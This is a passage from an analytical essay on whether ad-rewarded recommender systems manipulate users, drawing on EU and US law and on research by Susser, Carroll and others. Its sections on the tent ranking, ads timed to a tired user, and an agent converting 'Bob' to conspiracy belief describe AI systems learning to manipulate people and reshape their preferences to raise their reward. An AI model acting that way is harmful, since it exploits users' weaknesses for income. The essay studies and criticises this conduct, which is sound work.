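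Articles 34 and 35 could cover that case. Platforms must assess risks that include effects on consumer protection, and they must consider how they select and present ads. But the Commission has not used these articles against TikTok in this way. A separate part of the proceedings concerned only the transparency of advertising, and the Commission closed it in December 2025 after TikTok made binding commitments. Bot Mutiny also reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category with the same duties, so OpenAI will have to assess such risks too.

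### Steering toward whoever pays more

Franck and Peitz (2026) look at the problem through competition law in *Recommendation Power*. They define recommendation power as a platform's ability to steer users' choices while controlling whether businesses can reach those users. They list sixteen possible aims of a recommender. One is independent advice, and the others include selling sponsored places, creating space for ads, and engagement and retention.

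A second paper, Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, gives a simple rule for scoring an offer:

score = value to the user − α × price

With α at 1, the platform ranks offers by what the user gains after paying. If it also adds its own income to the score, it can steer users toward offers that are worse for them. Suppose tent A is worth €100 to a camper, costs €60 and earns the platform a €3 commission. Tent B is worth €95, costs €65 and earns €9. The camper gains €40 from A and €30 from B. If the platform gives each euro of commission twice the weight of a euro of the camper's gain, A scores 46 and B scores 48. The platform then ranks B first, and a camper who buys it gains €10 less than with A, while the platform earns €6 more.

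Franck and Peitz count it as possible exploitation when a platform steers users toward offers that pay it more, or makes unpaid results worse so that businesses have to buy prominence. A system rewarded for advertising income could learn to do either without being instructed to, since both raise its reward.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition rules for the most powerful platforms, covers only part of this. Its Article 6(5) forbids platforms from favouring their own services in rankings, but a shop that promotes tent B for the commission favours another company's product. The article also requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions, which might help the maker of tent A. Franck and Peitz conclude that the DMA constrains the design of recommenders but does not regulate recommendation power itself.

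Franck and Peitz also stress that steering is hard to prove. Tent B might rank first because it is more profitable, or because campers return it less often, and the ranking alone doesn't show which. A regulator that could see the training reward would have much better evidence of the platform's aim, but would still need to measure the effect on users. Sellers may also cut their prices if a new rule ranks cheap tents higher, and an experiment that holds prices fixed will miss that benefit. Franck and Peitz warn that measuring with fixed prices and measuring after prices adjust could even give opposite answers on whether a ranking rule helps or harms people.

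### The AI Act's threshold for manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with the same threshold of significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

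The first ban covers techniques with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a company can't escape it just by showing that it meant no harm. That matters for RL, where a system can find a harmful strategy that nobody intended. The word "purposefully" may still make the ban hard to apply when the strategy came from training. Also, under the Act's recitals, lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself.

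The harm threshold probably excludes most steering toward ads. If a feed leads ten million people to waste €5 each, they lose €50 million in total, but few of them suffer significant harm. The recitals recognise harm that accumulates over time, so the ban is more likely to apply when one person loses a lot, as when a chatbot steers someone in financial distress to repeated payday loans.

### Two new proposals

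The Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would apply to businesses of every kind, even where there is no significant harm. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements.

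Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point to a clarification under which continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", as buying something does. Keeping people watching by unfair means could therefore break consumer law even if they never bought anything. The law would then treat attention as something people can lose, whereas ByteDance's researchers counted a user who stayed as a success when they designed DEAR.

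The proposal is weaker on the systems behind the interface. It would add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). This would help only those who use it, and the recommender could keep the same reward. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the plan in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) for leaving too much of the work to users. The Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 of the proposal restricts only ads that use sensitive data or target known minors.

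The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, comes closer to regulating the reward. It would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials say the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. The word "solely" could weaken it a great deal, because a literal reading would allow a score that gives 99% of its weight to viewing time and 1% to stated preferences. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a separate, broader article of the act, under which platforms could not be designed or operated in ways likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, whatever signals they relied on. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree to both proposals.

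### Free expression and California's one-hour limit

Commission officials say the TikTok case isn't about removing content, but a rule against repetition can still shrink the audience for lawful speech. A dispersion model might group videos by someone recovering from an eating disorder with videos that encourage one. A lonely person may also want to see many videos by other lonely people.

The strength of this objection depends on the remedy. If TikTok stopped ranking by viewing time, the change would apply equally to videos about cooking and videos about depression, and nobody would have to decide which subjects are harmful. Dispersion does require that decision, so a regulator that demands stronger dispersion influences which lawful subjects people see less of. Requiring TikTok to stop ranking by viewing time is therefore easier to defend.

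In the United States, companies can raise this objection under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform expresses itself when it curates a feed by its own content standards, but did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A feed ranked purely by viewing time would be close to that kind.

California's law SB 976 restricts children's access to such feeds but does not regulate how they rank content. Rijo (2026) reports in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* that TikTok users under 18 have a default limit of one hour a day on the feed and need a parent's consent for a personalised feed. TikTok lost the initial court ruling, but the regional federal appeals court could still reverse it.

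A time limit is much easier to check than a reward, and where it works, a recommender gains nothing by making a child want a second hour. But the limit doesn't restrict what the recommender does in the first hour. If the reward is advertising income, the recommender can then increase it only by earning more per minute. Once a parent consents, the child gets the same kind of feed as before, chosen for the same reward. Martin reports that Commission officials made a similar comparison with TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama, saying it "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system.

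### What viewing time is worth to users

Viewing time also helps TikTok find videos that people enjoy. Most users probably rarely state their preferences, and new users have stated none. If TikTok dropped viewing time and put more weight on likes, the same loop could continue, since the Commission alleges that likes contribute to it too. Putting more weight on taps or views could reward misleading openings, because a video that disappoints after two seconds would count as much as one that people watch to the end.

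Franck and Peitz argue that an unfiltered list is the wrong standard for judging a recommender, since choosing among millions of items is part of the service. For TikTok, it would be fairer to compare the present feed with one that prioritizes users' stated preferences. The company could randomly assign users to the two feeds for several months, then let everyone try both and ask which they would rather keep. If people watched less on the second feed but preferred it, the lost viewing time would hurt TikTok and its advertisers rather than users.

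## When steering people toward an advertisement is wrong

A feed that people would choose to keep could still wrong them at particular moments. Suppose Ruth uses a video app that is free because it carries ads. Like DEAR, its recommender decides when to insert an ad, and its reward combines advertising income with keeping her on the app. Training on millions of people's records has identified two good times to show Ruth an ad for an €80 camping stove: early evening, when she is content after a video she enjoyed, and around 1 a.m., when she is tired and her swipes have slowed. The ad, the price and the "Sponsored" label are the same both times. Many people would find the evening ad harmless and the late one a little sinister. An account of manipulation should either explain why the late ad is worse or show that it isn't.

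### Influence that stays hidden

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide, to steer them toward the manipulator's ends. The paper contrasts it with persuasion and coercion. A manager who wants her sales staff to work late can argue that they would earn more commission, or offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can see what she is doing and can refuse. If she threatens their jobs and leaves them no acceptable alternative, she coerces them, but they still understand why they are giving in. People who have been manipulated don't fully understand why they acted as they did.

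Another of their examples concerns someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person aren't manipulating them, because the temptation is open. Friends who secretly arrange for the person to come across articles about alcohol and weight gain are manipulating them, even though the articles are accurate and lead to a decision the person would agree is better. On this account, manipulation requires neither a false belief nor a bad outcome.

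Ruth can see the stove ad and its label, but not why it appeared at 1 a.m., so the late ad is manipulative if it works by exploiting her tiredness. The evening ad is harder to judge. If being content only makes her willing to look at an ad, the timing is merely convenient, but if it makes her careless about the price, the feed is exploiting a weakness there too. A record of clicks and purchases would look the same in both cases.

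Covertness may also be the wrong thing to focus on. Suppose Ruth reads an article about how the feed times its ads. At 1 a.m. she might still be too tired to weigh that influence or defend herself against it, although Susser and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence can do both. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes fails, which seems about right.

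### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that a definition of manipulation might use. Each feature causes problems, so the paper does not settle on one definition.

| Feature | Meaning | In Ruth's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour raises the system's reward in training | Present at both times |
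| Intent | The system can be understood as planning how the behaviour will serve an objective | Disputed |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | The ad is visible, its timing is unexplained |
| Harm | The person is worse off than without the behaviour | Depends on the purchase, but likelier at 1 a.m. |

A recommender with an incentive to manipulate users may not do so, because training may never find the manipulative behaviour that would be rewarded. An untrained system could also do something manipulative by chance, so the incentive isn't strictly necessary.

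Covertness is hard to measure. People may be wrong about what a system is doing, and asking whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also suggest that people who know about an influence but don't agree to it are being coerced. That doesn't fit Ruth, who can notice an unwelcome ad and swipe past it.

If harm is part of the definition, whether the late ad manipulated Ruth depends on whether she later takes the stove camping or leaves it in its box. It seems odd that an otherwise acceptable ad could become manipulative because a rainy summer kept her from camping. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum avoid this problem in a shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by arguing that the deeper harm is to a person's autonomy, whatever the effect on their finances.

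Carroll, Chan and colleagues object to counting every intentional influence as manipulation, a simpler definition that some researchers have proposed. They argue that a system for ordering maths exercises exists to change what students believe, and that a student can ask for that. Ruth's case is different because she never asked for help in wanting a stove.

### When nobody intended it

Suppose the feed's engineers never thought about tiredness. They included the time of day and swipe speed in the state because these improved predictions, and through training the system learned to steer tired users toward advertisements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues quote a definition of manipulation from Susser and colleagues that requires the influence to be intentional, so it might seem that no one manipulated these users.

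One way to look for intent in the system itself is to check whether its behaviour depends on its influence on users. Engineers could retrain a copy of the feed on simulated users who buy no more readily when tired than when alert. If the copy no longer saves ads for 1 a.m., the original was showing them then because tired users buy more readily. Franklin and colleagues similarly distinguish a systematic pattern of manipulation from a chance occurrence. Ruth's feed would probably have intent in this sense, whether or not it has a mind.

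The answer is less clear under a stricter definition of intent, which Henry Ashton modelled on criminal law. The system must have had alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from it. Ruth's feed could have withheld the ad, it records purchases, and purchases raise its reward. But a Q-learning agent stores estimates of future reward and has no explicit model of how tiredness affects judgement, so it might count as intending the sale but probably not as intending to exploit Ruth's tiredness.

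We can decide who is responsible without resolving whether the system itself intends to manipulate users. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that designers must ensure their systems are safe, however unpredictable those systems become. They also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a person can manipulate without being aware of intending to, by pursuing an aim and being reckless about how to achieve it. This fairly describes a company that rewards a system for sales and never checks how it gets them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests either attributing the intention of the designers or the product to the system, or asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. Under financial law, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

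Foreseeability is the most useful of these standards because it depends on what the company has learned. In the first month, the engineers could honestly say that the late ads surprised them. Once their figures show that people cancel late-night orders three times as often as evening ones, leaving the reward unchanged is a decision, and the managers who make it are responsible for the result. The standard must also cover what a company could easily have checked, or companies would benefit from not looking. The stove maker is less responsible if it pays per sale and has no control over timing, but it still bears some responsibility because it sees the cancellations and can complain or stop buying ads.

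### The defence of advertising

A defender of the feed could argue that the stove may be just what Ruth needs, and that she might never have heard of it otherwise. As Susser and colleagues summarise the usual argument, ads inform people about products so that they can choose well among them, and this keeps supply and prices in line with demand. Ads also pay for a service that people much poorer than Ruth can use. In a Facebook experiment, users whose feed had no ads valued the service hardly more than users who saw ads. If ads routinely abused people, one would expect a larger gap.

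Choosing a good moment is ordinary salesmanship. A waiter offers dessert when diners are cheerful and stays away when they are arguing, and few people would call that manipulation. Ruth's feed may also be showing her fewer ads when she is busy or upset. Random timing would annoy her more and sell less, so the company might need to show more ads to earn the same amount.

There is also no neutral way to run a feed. Some video has to come before the ad, and the ad has to appear at some hour. Even a random schedule would sometimes catch Ruth when she was tired. Susser and colleagues accept that nobody decides free of influence, and that an autonomous person is only "part author" of their own life. Ruth knows that free apps carry ads, and she can delete this one. As an adult, she is entitled to buy a stove at 1 a.m., and a theory that treats her shopping as a symptom is somewhat insulting.

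This is enough to refute the claim that targeted advertising is wrong in itself. I think it also justifies the evening ad, unless there is evidence that contentment leads people to make poor purchases, but it is less convincing as a justification for the 1 a.m. ad.

### Where the feed differs from a waiter

Diners know that the waiter wants to sell dessert and can see the waiter looking at them. Ruth knows that the company wants to sell her things, but not that it times its ads by how slowly she swipes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that is hidden from the user. The stove ad arguably isn't manipulation by this definition, since an ad's objective is obvious. A video that the feed chose because it puts people in the mood to buy stoves would be manipulation, because Ruth sees it as just entertainment. The objection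 to hidden aims therefore applies more strongly to a recommender that chooses videos for their effect on ads than to one that only times the ads.

The waiter also has only one evening's observations, whereas the feed draws on months of Ruth's behaviour and comparisons with millions of other people, so it can respond to habits she has never noticed. People defend themselves against salespeople by recognising the pitch, but readers in the bookshop experiment rarely recognised one, even when a chatbot pushed hard for a sale.

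We learn little from averages like Facebook's about the people most at risk. In 2017 an Australian newspaper claimed that a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could target teenagers as young as 14 when they felt vulnerable. Facebook called the report misleading and said the features were meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target ads. Susser and colleagues point out that the company did not deny that its insights could be used that way. If insecure teenagers buy more, a system rewarded for sales can learn to detect when they are insecure without anyone naming the emotion. A decent salesperson won't sell to a drunk customer, but such a system will avoid showing ads at these moments only if its reward or a separate rule prevents it.

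Ruth agreed to see ads by using a free app, but she didn't agree to see them whenever she is least able to judge them, just as someone who lets a salesman call hasn't agreed to calls at 1 a.m. Being able to leave doesn't help her much, because rival apps earn money the same way and she is least likely to close the app when she is tired.

To find out how much the late ad depends on her tiredness, the company could randomly vary the hour at which people see the ad and let every buyer cancel free of charge the next morning. If 5 in 100 evening buyers canceled and 25 in 100 late-night buyers did, many of the late sales would be ones that buyers reject once they are rested. The company could also tell a random half of users why the ad appeared when it did. If the explanation sharply reduced sales, the timing had worked partly because people didn't know about it.

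With results like these, the late ad would be wrong, though not gravely wrong if it's for a stove that people can return. The same timing would be much worse in an ad for a casino or a lender. Susser and colleagues suggest that people may reasonably tolerate more influence as consumers than as voters, but this tolerance shouldn't extend to every product.

### Which preferences should judge

Asking people the next morning works only if the feed hasn't changed what they want. Suppose that over a year, the feed builds Ruth's interest in expensive outdoor equipment. At the start, she would have thought it absurd to spend €2,000 a year on gear. By the end, she gladly spends that much and cancels none of her purchases.

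Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. They add a variable, θ, for everything that affects how a person judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the state:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so a person can value the same event differently at different times. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every θ the person could come to have.

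In the main example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. By his original standards, the first showing is worth −100, but it makes him a believer, so he values each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, two showings total 0 and three total 100, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him. They argue that RL recommenders implicitly use the same objective when they add up clicks over time.

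They also prove a more general result for a person whose preferences can change permanently. If the best average reward per step is clearly higher after the change, an agent with a long enough horizon always has an incentive to cause it.

The paper compares eight objectives. Six of them judge Ruth's year as follows:

| Preferences that count | Verdict on Ruth's year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
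| Hers at each moment | Good, if later pleasure outweighs early reluctance | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Her final ones | Good | Approves any influence that people end up endorsing |
| Her initial ones | Bad | Can block growth and changes of mind |
| Those she would have had without the system | Probably bad | Assumes her natural development is good enough |
| One privileged set, such as her reflective preferences | Depends on who specifies them | Someone has to choose the set |
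| All that she could come to have | Bad if any version of her would prefer no feed | Often permits no action at all |

Of the other two objectives, one requires the user's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system, and the other counts only the next step. Both can make a system nearly useless, and a system that counts only the next step can still influence people, for example with clickbait.

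Following a user's initial preferences can turn out badly, though it seems the safest choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

The sixth standard, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues call unambiguous desirability, requires every version of the person to judge the system at least as good as having no system. Suppose early Ruth rates a year without the feed at 6 and a year with it at 4, while later Ruth rates them at 3 and 9. The feed fails because early Ruth rates the year without it higher. If the feed had introduced her to free local walks, early Ruth might rate the year with it at 8 and later Ruth at 5, and it would pass.

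We can't tell from these numbers which influences are legitimate. If Ruth had come to love swimming over the year instead of expensive gear, the ratings could be identical, but most people would side with her later self. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make the same point with the example of Bob, which looks quite different when someone tells another story with the same mathematics.

Reflective preferences seem to me the best standard, provided that Ruth reflects on how she changed as well as on what she now wants. Someone would have to tell her that the feed encouraged this hobby because outdoor shops pay well for ads. If she is still glad, the objection is weaker. But the feed has also shaped how she judges the change, so her approval can't be the only evidence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they want to use a service, for example how much time they would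 like to spend on it next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. If the two answers conflict and the company profits from the change, the earlier answer should usually prevail, because otherwise the company could justify the change with approval it helped produce.

Most of this difficulty would remain even if a system served only its users' welfare. But Ruth's feed is designed to satisfy a version of her only when doing so brings in money or keeps her on the app.

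### A million choices

The argument so far concerns one person, but a feed can have a billion users. If better timing made each of them 0.1 percentage points more likely to buy something the next time they saw an ad, they would make a million extra purchases in total. If Ruth faced one such choice a week, she would make about one extra purchase in 19 years, and she could never tell which one it was.

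The company could easily detect the effect, but people outside it would find that practically impossible. An experiment needs about 315,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.1%. That is a tiny fraction of such a feed's users, so the company would routinely know about an effect of this size. The independent experiment on X's algorithm had 4,965 participants in all.

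A policy should be judged by all its expected effects, not by one showing of one ad. This holds even if none of a billion users has a serious complaint about the risk to them individually, because the effect on the people affected is not small. A million people bought something they otherwise wouldn't have bought. If each spent €20 and a third of them regret it, they have wasted nearly €7 million between them, and their loss is unusual only in that nobody can identify them. Similarly, a factory that gives each of a billion people a one-in-a-million chance of cancer causes about a thousand cancers, and it couldn't defend itself by pointing out that no patient can prove where theirs came from.

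The average may also hide a much worse pattern. Everyone might become 0.1 percentage points more likely to buy, or two million people with some weakness might become 50 points more likely while nobody else changes. Both produce a million extra purchases. In the second case, the feed has seriously wronged those people, and the company could find them by breaking down its results by type of user.

Scale multiplies benefits too. If the million purchases are good ones, the policy has done a lot of good, so size alone doesn't make steering wrong, but it does add power. A manager who changes one weight in a reward can redirect a million choices without persuading anyone or asking permission. That might decide which stove manufacturer survives, and if the choices were votes, a shift of 0.1 points could decide a close election.

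A shared objective also removes a protection that people get from having many advisers. If some shopkeepers push the more expensive of two stoves and others push the cheaper one, their biases partly cancel out, and a customer who distrusts one shopkeeper can ask another. A single feed rewarded for income pushes all its users toward whatever earns money.

Personalisation complicates this, because it can spread sales across more products. At Kuaishou, small and medium-sized advertisers gained when the company adopted its model trained on income. But people's purchases can become more varied while the reasons behind their recommendations become more alike. Singing in a choir or visiting a neighbour earns advertisers little, so training a feed on income does little to make it encourage anyone to do either. Several recommenders with different objectives would protect people better than one recommender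 with a larger catalogue.

### Feed settings as a form of consent

Much of the objection about consent would disappear if people could tell a feed how to influence them. On 13 October 2026, Meta introduced a Facebook control that partly allows this. Users can already add or remove topics in the list of interests that Facebook has inferred about them. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that they can now also describe what they want in their own words, in the main feed and in Reels, Facebook's short videos. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested".

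This is an improvement. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that watching a video to the end could mean that Ruth enjoyed it, that it frightened her or that she was checking whether it was true. A sentence from her is much better evidence of what she wants. It also takes her little effort, which matters because few people would work through a long menu of settings.

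But the system weighs her request against other signals and may not follow it. Trattner reports that Meta combines instructions with existing signals, and that TikTok says its own topic controls do not remove a subject entirely. A newly added interest gets extra weight only for a limited period, according to Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026). On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a request to the algorithm lasts three days, PPC Land reports. A temporary request suits someone who wants more basketball posts during a big game, but it is a poor fit for someone recovering from a gambling problem who never wants to see betting again.

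The controls also don't cover the troubling part of Ruth's case. She can ask for fewer camping videos, but not for a feed that ignores how tired she is. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that an earlier Instagram control returned an error when its reporter asked for fewer "ads". Ads have their own settings, which aren't included in *User Control*, Meta's list of feed controls.

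Since December 2025, Meta has used people's interactions with its generative AI features to personalise ads as well as content (Meta, 2025). If the new control counts as one of those features, Ruth's request for more camping videos could also lead to more ads for camping stoves.

In Europe, people have been able to refuse ads by paying. The EU's top court ruled that Meta must get users' consent before showing them personalised ads, and the company responded with an ad-free subscription. In November 2024 it cut the web price from €9.99 to €5.99 a month, after regulators had accused it of breaking EU rules by making users either pay or accept personalised ads, according to Fortune (2024). A fee makes the exchange clear, but people with little money are less free to refuse, and a badly timed loan ad may hurt them most.

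Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user changes it, that people should be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and that platforms should explain what they will show instead. For ads, consent would also have to cover the method. Ruth would need a setting such as "don't use my mood or tiredness to time ads", and the company would have to apply it to the reward and the state as well as to the list of topics. An auditor could check this by comparing when ads appear for people with the setting on and people with it off.

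Even then, someone who never opened the settings would not have consented. Trattner argues that better controls can't replace safe defaults for such people. The company could leave the timing off until a user turns it on. If few did, that would be fairly good evidence that the rest had never agreed to it.
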